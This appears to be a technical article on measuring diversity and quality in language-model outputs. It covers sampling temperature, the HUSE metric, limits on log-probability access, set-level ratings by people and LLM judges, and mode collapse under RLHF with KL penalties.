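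Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts each token separately, so its results differ from those of adjusting the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose a text can start with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A leads to two texts with overall probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. At a temperature of 0.5, token-by-token sampling still chooses A 50% of the time. Whole-text sampling squares the four probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises A to 58% because A leads to the most likely text.

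Selective sampling was meant to sample whole texts in this way but avoid the trap by discarding every text with a log-probability above the cutoff. Its poor ratings suggest that the trap is not the only problem with likelihood. In another test, workers compared pairs of texts with equal likelihoods. They clearly preferred texts sampled at an ordinary temperature of 0.7 to texts sampled directly from the model, so they must have cared about something that likelihood doesn't measure.

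Whole-text sampling has worked better on problems with checkable answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) repeatedly regenerated the end of an answer from a random point and used the answer's likelihood to decide whether to keep the change. This raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary low-temperature sampling. The best setting raised probabilities to the fourth power, which corresponds to λ = 0.25, and higher powers did not help.

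Training a model to maximize its own confidence is riskier. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several such rewards on a small Qwen model. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token led the model to pad its answers with repetition.

### Later tests of likelihood and quality

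Research on newer models finds the 2020 curve less consistently. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared likelihood with writing quality for 64 combinations of models and datasets. For human-written text, quality peaked at an intermediate likelihood in 22 cases and had no significant relationship with likelihood in 28. The trap is therefore not universal, at least within the range of likelihoods found in coherent writing.

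The direction of the relationship between probability and score can depend on whether the researcher compares individual texts or collections of texts. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) studied a Llama 2 model trained on human preferences, comparing a reward model's scores with the probabilities from the model before that training. Individual texts with higher probabilities tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. Across collections sampled in different ways, the correlation between average probability and average score was −0.93. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 50,000 collections were resampled from only 25 sampling setups.

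LLM judges can favor predictable text even when they rate originality. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), texts with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores on all 11 qualities the judges rated, including novelty and surprise. The correlation was weak for surprise and moderate for novelty. A simple correlation can't show whether scores peak at intermediate perplexity.

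Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training strengthens this preference by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through successive training stages. Training made the models' stories 7% to 25% less surprising per token to a model from the other family. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The more serious problem was that one trained judge, when asked which story was more creative, preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time. If an evaluator used that judge's answers as the quality part of G, nonsense would no longer lower the score, and the entropy bonus would favor it at any positive λ.

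## Limits of schemes that need model probabilities

HUSE and the entropy bonus can both detect a collapsed model because they use its probabilities, which raters never see. But evaluators often can't get those probabilities for the most widely used models. Even when they can, the probability of an exact string of words is an imperfect measure of the variety of a model's ideas.

### What commercial interfaces return

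The entropy bonus needs only a model's probabilities for its own outputs. HUSE also needs the model's probability for each of 100 human-written sentences. If a company returns log-probabilities only for text its model generates, an outsider can calculate the entropy bonus but not HUSE.

In late 2026, several leading models did not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an older interface with options to repeat the user's text and return log-probabilities, which together appear to offer a way to score human sentences. That interface lists only three old models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

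Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google restricted access to log-probabilities within about a year of offering it. In July 2025, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for each token Gemini chose and its top alternatives. Later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply said this was intended for all Gemini 3 models.

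Some companies also fix the sampling settings. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the layer reduces higher values to 1. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom temperatures. An evaluator therefore can't match these models' entropies by adjusting temperature, which was the way to avoid choosing λ.

These practical limits mainly affect outsiders. A company can evaluate its own models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate its probability for any text. Hosting services can help too. For example, Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* documents options for repeating a prompt and returning log-probabilities.

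### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users usually see only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. Write r for one possible piece of reasoning. The probability of an answer y is then a sum over everything the model might have thought first:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r).

Nobody can list every r, so even the model's developer can't calculate this sum exactly.

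The log-probabilities of the visible answer aren't a safe substitute. Suppose a model picks one of ten cities at random while reasoning and then names it. Once the reasoning is complete, the answer has a probability of 1. An evaluator who used only the visible tokens would estimate an entropy of zero and conclude that the model had collapsed, although its true entropy is 2.30. Including the reasoning tokens causes the opposite error, because a model that always answered "Valparaíso" after differently worded reasoning would look varied. With Y for the answer and R for the reasoning, the true entropy lies between the two:

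H(Y | R) ≤ H(Y) ≤ H(R, Y).

A better approach is to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the answer's probability after each one. This gives an unbiased estimate of p(y | x), but it is unreliable for rare answers. If Paris is one of the ten cities, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 samples picks it. The estimated probability is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. A long human answer may need far more samples than is practical.

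Another easy mistake with HUSE is to score each model answer using the reasoning that produced it, but each human answer using newly sampled reasoning. In the ten-city example, every model answer would then get a probability of 1, while nine in ten human answers would get 0. A classifier could identify the source of 95% of texts, so a model that matched people perfectly would get a HUSE of 0.1. Sampling new reasoning for both kinds of answer avoids this error.

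### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models pose a similar problem, because many sequences of drafts can end in the same text. Franca and Tong explain that the text's probability is a sum over these sequences, and that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps and the length of the text. Researchers can calculate a lower bound on the log-probability for some of these models, but how tight the bound is varies between model families.

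The entropy bonus is vulnerable to this unevenness. If the bound on log-probability is 10 units too low on average, the entropy estimate is 10 units too high, and with λ = 0.1 the model gains one rating point. Using bounds causes fewer problems for HUSE. As long as the evaluator calculates the bound the same way for human and model texts, a poor bound only gives the classifier less information, and a low HUSE still shows that the two kinds of text differ.

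Likelihood also measures a model's predictions, which may not reflect the text its sampler produces. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9 for three trained versions of a diffusion model. The prediction loss on held-out text got worse in all 15 comparisons. But when they sampled the public version at 0.9 with slightly coarser random numbers, an LLM judge rated the outputs higher for both quality and diversity at all four step counts it assessed.

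The mismatch arises because the model fills in several tokens at once, each independently of the others. Suppose half of all texts mention New York and half mention Los Angeles. A model that predicts each word correctly but draws both at the same time will write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter. This fault would show up in the exact probability of the sampler's output, but not in a probability calculated from the separate predictions.

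### Human texts with zero probability

Claude 4.7 and later models accept only one value for nucleus sampling, 0.99, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, together holding roughly 1% of the probability. A human text gets zero probability if even one of its tokens is among those discarded.

Suppose a model predicts human writing perfectly, but its sampler always discards exactly 1% of the probability at each token. The sampler can still produce about 82% of human texts that are 20 tokens long (0.99²⁰), but only 0.7% of those with 500 tokens. It produces these texts more often than people do, so the ideal HUSE score equals the share of human texts it can still produce. The score is therefore 0.82 for the short texts and 0.007 for the long ones, even though a reader might find the long texts just as varied as human writing.

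Evaluators can avoid taking the logarithm of zero by sampling from the full distribution 1% of the time, which adds only about 0.01 to the ideal score for long texts. The near-zero score is mathematically correct, since people and the truncated model rarely produce the same long strings. But it measures lost variety poorly, and better access to the model wouldn't change that.

### What raters can add

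HUSE also depends on typicality ratings. On Hashimoto and colleagues' scale, a correct but surprising answer ranked just one step above an invalid one, so an original joke could score almost as badly as a factual error. Asking raters about quality instead would make HUSE-Q a better measure of quality but weaken the case for using the ratings in place of human probabilities.

The ratings help the classifier only if they differ between human and model texts, and untrained readers often struggle to tell the two apart. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reports that such readers did no better than chance with text from GPT-3, and that brief training raised their accuracy to no more than 55%. Experience seems to matter more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of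 AI-generated text* that a majority vote of five frequent users misclassified one of 300 articles. This evidence is indirect, because guessing a text's source is a different task from rating its typicality, but it suggests that the choice of raters could matter a great deal.

If the ratings carry no information, HUSE can still catch a collapsed model but may miss answers that a model merely overuses.

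HUSE also becomes more expensive as models improve, though a larger budget can solve this problem, unlike the ones that follow. Text that is harder to tell from human writing may need more than the original 20 raters per sentence. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Longer text also takes more time to rate. If each long answer takes two minutes, 4,000 ratings take about 133 hours, and the evaluator has to repeat the work for each new model.

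### When a quality flaw counts as lost diversity

HUSE-D assumes that people notice flaws in quality, so it counts any flaw that raters miss as lost diversity. This assumption fails for plausible factual errors.

Suppose people give ten correct answers equally often. A model gives the same ten answers half the time, at 5% each, and gives 100 plausible but false answers the other half, at 0.5% each. Raters who don't check facts find all 110 equally typical, so HUSE-Q is 1. The classifier can use the model's probabilities to recognize the false answers, so it mistakes only the model's correct answers for human ones. These are a quarter of all texts, so HUSE and HUSE-D are both 0.5.

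Judged by HUSE-D, the diversity score, the model seems to have lost half its variety, although it gives every human answer and 100 more. If the evaluator hires raters who recognize the errors, HUSE-Q falls to 0.5 and HUSE-D rises to 1, while HUSE stays at 0.5. HUSE is right in both cases, but how it divides between quality and diversity depends on how much the raters know.

HUSE-D can't exceed 1 with perfect classifiers, but it can in a small sample, because a nearest-neighbor classifier sometimes does worse when it gets a second, unhelpful number. HUSE-D exceeds 1 when HUSE is higher than HUSE-Q, although the caption in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper reverses this condition. The only published value above 1, the language model's 1.02, doesn't fit the formula, but swapping the published HUSE and HUSE-Q would produce it exactly. Those two scores differ by only two mistakes in 200 sentences,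 which is too small a difference to interpret.

### Different words for the same idea

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, so a change in wording can look like a loss of ideas. Suppose people use ten metaphors for time equally often, and begin each one with "Time is" in 90% of cases and "Time's" in the rest. Model A also uses all ten equally often, but begins 90% of them with "Time's". Model B shares the human preference for "Time is" but knows only two of the metaphors, which it uses equally often.

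| Writer | Metaphors | Share with "Time is" | Ideal HUSE score | Chance that two outputs share a metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 10 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 2 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

People give the "Time is" version of each metaphor a probability of 0.09 and Model A gives it 0.01, with the figures reversed for "Time's". The smaller of the two probabilities for each string add up to 10 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2. Model B gets the same total because its two metaphors account for 20% of human answers. If raters find all the strings equally typical, HUSE-D is 0.2 for both models, even though Model A keeps all ten metaphors and mostly just changes "Time is" to "Time's", while Model B has lost eight of them.

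The "front office" headline is a real example of this problem. Hashimoto and colleagues classified it as a diversity failure. The summarization model rarely used the phrase, but it could still report the same news.

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an idea would fix this in principle, but anything longer than a few words has too many wordings to list. Summing over hidden reasoning is difficult for the same reason. The evaluator would also have to decide which texts express the same idea. A simpler option, which requires no model probabilities, is to sample many outputs and group them by meaning, as Amin and colleagues did with an LLM judge.

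### Choosing whose writing to match

HUSE treats the reference texts as the target, so its score depends on which texts someone chooses. For dialogue, Hashimoto and colleagues used Reddit comments after removing any with profanity, words outside a list of 10,000, or fewer than ten upvotes. The resulting score measures similarity to popular, clean Reddit comments, with typicality judged by crowdworkers who had to be in the United States.

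A reference written by experts would set a higher standard, but it would also need different raters. Hashimoto and colleagues tested typicality ratings on Reddit partly because crowdworkers knew the site well. Those workers may have little idea how often a cardiologist would phrase an explanation a certain way. Asking specialists would help, but Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that human evaluation is especially slow and expensive when it requires expertise.

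HUSE penalizes a model for writing better than the references, and this penalty can outweigh the one for a serious loss of diversity. Suppose people give each of ten good answers 6% of the time and make an obvious mistake the other 40% of the time. One model gives the ten good answers equally often and never makes a mistake, so its ideal score is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. A second model makes the same mistakes as often as people do but gives only five of the good answers, at 12% each. Its ideal score is 5 × 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is higher even though the first model is more accurate and more varied.

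The quality part, HUSE-Q, is misleading here too. If the ratings separate good answers from mistakes, the first model scores 0.6 and the second a perfect 1. This is because HUSE-Q measures how well the ratings distinguish a model's text from human text, regardless of which is better. Reporting each side's average rating would show which is better, and removing mistakes from the reference texts would stop copying them from raising a model's HUSE score. The evaluator still wouldn't know which good answers belong in the target or how often each should appear.

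The HUSE results described earlier all date from 2019, before the first modern chatbots, and it is unclear whether anyone has since calculated the score for one. An open-weight chatbot with its reasoning turned off would be the easiest to test, because an evaluator could calculate its probability for any answer. The hardest part would probably be finding suitable human answers, since few people write the long, formatted replies that chatbots give.

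## Asking people to rate sets of outputs

An evaluator who can't get a model's probabilities can still give the model the same prompt several times and ask people to judge the outputs together. This is called a set-level rating. It requires at least two outputs because a single one can't reveal repetition.

Hashimoto and colleagues dismissed asking people to rate sets in 2019 as expensive and unnecessary. It was unnecessary for them because HUSE gets its information about diversity from model probabilities, but several leading models no longer return those. The expense has turned out to be moderate. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, paid $360 for 2,000 ratings of sets, a little over twice the cost of the 4,000 single-sentence ratings that HUSE needs.

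### Four ways to ask

Tevet and Berant compared four tasks for crowdworkers:

- Absolute rating: read a set of responses and rate its diversity from 1 to 5.
- Ranking: read two sets and pick the more diverse one.
- Pairwise similarity: rate how similar each pair of responses in a set is. The researchers then average the ratings, and a low average means high diversity.
- Rating by aspect: rate only the diversity of the content, or only that of the form (wording and sentence structure).

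In a pilot with graduate students, raters gave low diversity scores to badly written sets even when the responses varied, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. The limit of ten is therefore a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold.

To reduce the influence of quality on diversity ratings, the final questionnaire included a separate question about quality. Each worker wrote a response to the prompt, which ensured that they had read it, then rated the quality of one response in the set. Finally, they rated the set's diversity, with an instruction to ignore quality.

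Tevet and Berant first had models generate sets of outputs at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked how closely each measure of diversity followed the temperature. People's absolute ratings had rank correlations with temperature of 0.69 to 0.81 on three tasks, while a simple count of distinct word sequences had correlations of 0.76 to 0.91. The researchers concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording, so the lower correlations don't mean that people are worse judges of diversity. At a temperature of 1.1, for example, one story about a fire ended with "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", which adds new word sequences but no new idea.

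Rating pairs was expensive, at $1,120, because a set of five responses contains ten pairs. The results also correlated less strongly with temperature than absolute ratings did (0.74 against 0.81 on the same task). Part of that gap may come from set size, since workers who gave absolute ratings saw ten responses. Ranking two sets gave higher correlations, but the automatic measures also improved in that format, so the researchers found neither ranking nor absolute rating clearly better.

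### Sets written to be alike or different

For their main experiment, Tevet and Berant needed sets of responses with a known level of diversity. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. The wording varies in both sets, but only the first contains different ideas. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while the other set had five ways of saying "not much".

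The researchers collected 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. Ten other workers rated each set. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the intended diversity and, in brackets, the share of sets that the best possible cutoff would classify correctly.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
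|---|---|---|---|
| People, overall diversity | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |
| People, content only | 0.84 (94%) | 0.67 (83%) | 0.75 (88%) |
| People, form only | 0.35 (65%) | 0.56 (79%) | 0.40 (68%) |
| Sentence-BERT, a model that compares meanings | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |

The human correlations are better than they look because the intended diversity has only two levels. Even ratings that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.87.

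People's overall ratings had higher correlations than every automatic measure on all three tasks, though their lead on replies was small. That lead grew when the researchers selected sets for which counting word sequences didn't help. The correlation on replies was then 0.70 for people's ratings and 0.60 for Sentence-BERT. The experiment tested the automatic measures of 2020, so it doesn't show that people would beat current ones. It also used extreme cases, and telling five ideas from one idea reworded five times is easier than telling five ideas from three.

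Raters found it hard to judge form separately from content. Both kinds of set had varied wording, yet ratings of form correlated at 0.56 with content diversity on replies. Asking only about content gave almost the same results as asking about diversity in general.

### Naming what should vary

The exact question mattered much more with images. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed raters two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. Raters could also call the sets equal or say they couldn't answer. For a pilot, they built test cases from ten pairs, each combining a subject with an attribute that should vary, such as apples and their color.

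When the question didn't name the attribute, raters gave the expected answer in 30.0% of comparisons between sets of four and 26.7% between sets of eight. Naming it raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. Asking raters to count the variants in each set before comparing the sets raised the figure for sets of eight to 77.9%.

The test's design partly explains the poor result for the general question. If one set shows different objects in the same color and the other shows apples in different colors, a rater could reasonably call the first more diverse, but the answer key considered only color. Naming the aspect may have made so little difference in Tevet and Berant's study because their sets differed mainly in content, which left raters no other obvious difference to judge.

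Albuquerque and colleagues then compared five image generators on 86 pairs of subjects and attributes. Five raters judged each comparison between sets of eight images. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was above 0.8 throughout. The researchers drew each model's ten sets per prompt from only 20 images, so each image appeared about four times and the ten comparisons were not independent.

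Raters can count only the differences they can see. In the pilot, one set was meant to contain chairs made of eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four. Some materials, such as iron and aluminum, looked much the same. Text poses a similar problem when two answers reach the same conclusion through different arguments, because an evaluator has to decide whether to count them as one answer or two.

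Text also takes much longer to compare than images. The average image comparison took 32 seconds. Reading one set of eight 500-word essays at 240 words a minute takes about 17 minutes, and the rater then has to read the second set.

### Keeping varied nonsense from counting

A model can make its outputs more different from each other by making them worse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested this with short sentences about everyday scenes, each of which had to include given words such as "dog", "throw" and "frisbee". Scrambling the word order raised a diversity measure based on overlapping word sequences from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100, but had less effect on measures based on meaning.

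Tevet and Berant told raters to ignore quality, so a set of eight unrelated, useless answers can get a high score. In September 2026, Amin and colleagues introduced GroupEval, which uses an LLM judge to score quality and diversity separately on the same set. The judge reads eight outputs in random order, with the model names hidden. It gives each output up to two points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate repetition, or a zero overall if the text is empty or corrupted. The quality score is the average of these totals, rescaled to 0 to 10.

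The judge then sorts the valid outputs into groups with distinct content. A new topic, purpose, genre or structure starts a new group, but a paraphrase or a change of names doesn't. For n outputs, of which V are valid, let p_k be the share of the valid outputs in group k. The diversity score is

10 × (V / n) × (−Σ p_k log p_k) / log n.

The fraction on the right is the entropy of the groups divided by its maximum for n outputs. In the table below, each letter stands for a group and × for an invalid output.

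| Eight outputs | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
| AAAAAAAB | 1.81 |
| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

Of the two sets that score 3.33, one contains two ideas repeated four times each, and the other contains four ideas and four useless texts. The quality score distinguishes them if the valid texts are good, because the second set can't score above 5. NoveltyBench, a benchmark from 2025, also sorts outputs into distinct groups and takes quality into account.

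Adding a second single-output score would not detect a loss of diversity the way sorting does. Amin and colleagues proved that for any two such scores, for example fluency and variety of words, a generator with at most two different outputs can achieve any of the best possible trade-offs between the averages. That generator would score at most 3.33 for diversity on GroupEval.

They also compared MDLM, an older diffusion language model, with DiDi-Instruct, a newer one built to generate text in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct had better generative perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. But MDLM scored 1.8 to 4.7 points higher for diversity in all eight. Its quality was also higher in seven comparisons and equal in the other.

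A similar quality score separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems well. That result supports GroupEval's quality scoring, but it doesn't test the sorting, where the judge must decide whether two texts differ in meaning.

### Comparing sets with an LLM judge

The order of the sets can badly affect LLM judges. When Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second in 87% of cases, even though the researchers shuffled the order. They switched to asking for a score from 1 to 5 for each set, added examples scored by people, and averaged five runs.

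Five people with linguistic training rated 70 pairs of well-written sets as a check on the new procedure. GPT-4o's preferences matched an individual rater's in 80.6% of cases on average. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, this means two raters agreed on about 72.5% of pairs.

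The judge therefore agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which is possible if it usually agreed with the majority. The five raters disagreed so often that even a judge that always agreed with the majority would match individual raters only about 82% to 86% of the time. GPT-4o came close to the best achievable result on this task, but the sets contained only four short sentences each, and the result may not carry over to essays or stories.

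Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, published a detailed protocol for comparing sets of creative writing. They used it on 32 prompts, with a DeepSeek model as the judge:

1. Generate six responses to the prompt from each of two models, and cut each response to 6,000 characters.
2. Label the sets A and B without naming the models, and shuffle both the order of the sets and the order of the responses within each.
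3. Ask the judge to list invalid responses, and tell it to give no credit for incoherence, changed names or simple synonyms.
4. Have the judge compare the sets on five aspects: language, organization, perspective, tone and imagery. Each comparison gets a whole number from +3 (A is substantially more diverse) to −3 (B is), with a short explanation.
5. Ask for a separate overall margin on the same scale.
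6. Repeat the comparison until there are three shuffled versions, reverse the signs where necessary so that a positive number always favors the same model, and average the overall margins.
7. Divide the average by 6 and add 0.5, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
8. Average each model's scores over its opponents and then over the prompts, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling the prompts.

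The three shuffled orders reduce the effect of position but can't remove it, because one set must come first more often than the other. Running every comparison in both orders would put each set first equally often.

Hou and colleagues reported that their training method raised diversity by 5.8% over the original model. That figure is the relative increase in a diversity score, not in the number of ideas. If the original model scored about 0.5, the new one scored about 0.53, which corresponds to an average margin of roughly 0.17. A margin of 1 means "slightly more diverse", so the improvement was small.

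The instructions also tell the judge not to require different plots or themes, since the prompt may dictate them. A model that told one story in six styles could therefore do well. That suits an evaluation of style, but evaluating ideas would require a different prompt, such as GroupEval's request to sort outputs by content.

### How many outputs a set needs

If a model has N equally likely answers, the chance that k independent outputs include at least one repeat is

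1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (k − 1)/N).

Each factor is the chance that the next output differs from all the earlier ones. The same formula gives the chance that two people in a group share a birthday.

| Outputs in the set | 10 possible answers | 100 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 70% | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 98% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 37% | 4% |
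| 20 | 100% | 87% | 17% |
| 50 | 100% | over 99.99% | 71% |

The chance of a repeat first exceeds 50% at 5 outputs for a model with ten possible answers, 13 for a model with a hundred and 38 for a model with a thousand. The number of outputs needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible answers. Real models favor some answers over others, which makes repeats more likely than in the table.

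Severe repetition is therefore almost always visible in a set of eight or ten outputs, but milder repetition often isn't. Diversity scores calculated from a small set have the same limitation. With eight valid outputs and perfect sorting, the average GroupEval score would be about 7.9 for a model with ten equally likely answers, 9.8 for a model with a hundred and 10.0 for a model with a thousand. The last two scores are nearly the same, although one model has ten times as many answers as the other.

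An evaluator can collect more small sets instead of showing raters larger ones. A set of eight contains 28 pairs, so a hundred sets for the same prompt contain 2,800. On average, 280 of those pairs would match for the model with ten answers, 28 for the model with a hundred and 2.8 for the model with a thousand. No rater has to read more than eight outputs, but at Tevet and Berant's price of 18 cents per rating, ten ratings of each set would cost $180 for a single prompt.

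### What a small set misses

Even a set without repeats may have the wrong mix of answers. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a survey question, about 70% of the answers in a simulated sample should be "yes" too. A set of eight has exactly five "yes" answers 25% of the time when the true share is 70%, and 22% of the time when it is 50%, so seeing five barely helps a rater tell which share is correct. Raters would also need to see human answers to know what the model was leaving out.

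Repetition can also be spread too thinly to show up in a small set. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. In one run of 209 stories by a Qwen model, about a tenth of the characters were named Elara throughout the run, even though software picked each story's names at random from several sets the model had proposed.

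If each story had one named character, and a tenth of those characters were called Elara, only about 19% of sets of eight stories would contain the name twice or more. A rater shown one of the other 81% would see no sign that the name was overused. Across the whole run, Elara would still appear about 20 times.

Sets drawn from one prompt also can't show whether a model's answers to different prompts resemble each other. A model might write eight different stories about a lighthouse and eight different stories about a bakery, but use the same eight plots for both. Raters would notice the repetition only if they saw the two sets together.

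Evaluators can choose sets to match the kind of diversity they care about. A set of answers to one repeated prompt shows how much the answers vary when many people type the same request. Real users phrase their requests differently, so a set of answers to their actual prompts would better show how similar the answers they receive are. But some of the variation in that set would come from the prompts rather than the model, and comparing the set with human answers to the same prompts would help separate the two sources.

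### Whether readers notice repetition over time

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day eventually sees far more than eight outputs, and might notice habits that no single rating would reveal. The study of character names by Mozo Quesada and colleagues comes close to testing this. They found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had only 14 names and used them equally. Their best method tracked the names a model had already used and rejected the common ones, which cut the figure to 0.4%.

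Three readers then compared pairs of stories without knowing how the researchers had produced them. In 12 pairs, one story came from the unmodified model and the other from the new method. Most readers found the names more natural in the new method's story in six pairs and in the unmodified model's story in two, with four ties. A six-to-two split could easily be chance (p = 0.29), so a large fall in repetition didn't produce a clear preference among people who judged one pair at a time.

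The evidence is weak either way. With eight decided pairs, only a unanimous result would have been statistically significant, and one of the readers was the paper's first author. Because the readers judged pairs of single stories, the experiment can't show whether people who read many stories by one model would notice the names.

Franca and Tong's raters may have come to recognize CoBit-M's stock phrases, but their experiment couldn't separate familiarity from other explanations. A direct test would give people a series of stories from one model and compare their ratings of the last story with ratings from people who read only that story.

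Readers who learn to recognize a model's habits may still miss new ones. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models not to use their 20 most common names, matches on those names almost disappeared, but matches on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4% of all pairs. Google's Gemma began to use the name "Hemlock", which appeared 44 times. A rater who had learned to mark down "Elara" would have had no reason to object to any one of those stories.

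## How single-output ratings shape preference-based training

Single-output ratings can't detect a loss of diversity, so a developer who trains a model on them may cause a loss that the ratings don't penalize. Whether diversity actually falls also depends on what raters prefer and on how strongly the training algorithm reacts to small differences in score.

### From choices to rewards

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, r(y), for an answer y. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to the choices:

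P(raters prefer y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Developers adjust the reward model until this formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The formula is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. If y scores 0.3 higher than z, raters should prefer y about 57% of the time.

Each comparison involves two texts, but the resulting score applies to a single text and does not depend on how often the model writes it. If both texts came from a model that had collapsed to one answer, the rater would see the same answer twice and could only call a tie.

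In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable in order to raise the average reward, Σ p(y) r(y). This average is a mean rating with the reward model in place of the rater, so by the linearity proof some collapsed model always reaches the maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing this average unavoidably makes the model collapse. That is slightly too strong, because if several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. But exact ties are rare, because a reward model gives each text a precise number.

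### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution, p₀. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β D(p‖p₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As with the entropy bonus, there is a single best distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives J(p) = β log Z − β D(p‖p*), which is highest only when p equals p*. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is one.

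Suppose the starting model gives ten answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than each of the other nine. That answer's share in the best distribution is e^(0.3/β) / (e^(0.3/β) + 9).

| β | Favorite's share | Share of each other answer | Chance that two outputs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 13% | 9.7% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 3.4% | 0.49 |
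| 0.05 | 98% | 0.2% | 0.96 |

At β = 0.05, an answer that raters would prefer only 57% of the time makes up 98% of the outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward produces an exponential difference in probability. They describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely.

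How strongly β restrains the model depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 may therefore be a much stronger restraint in one project than in another.

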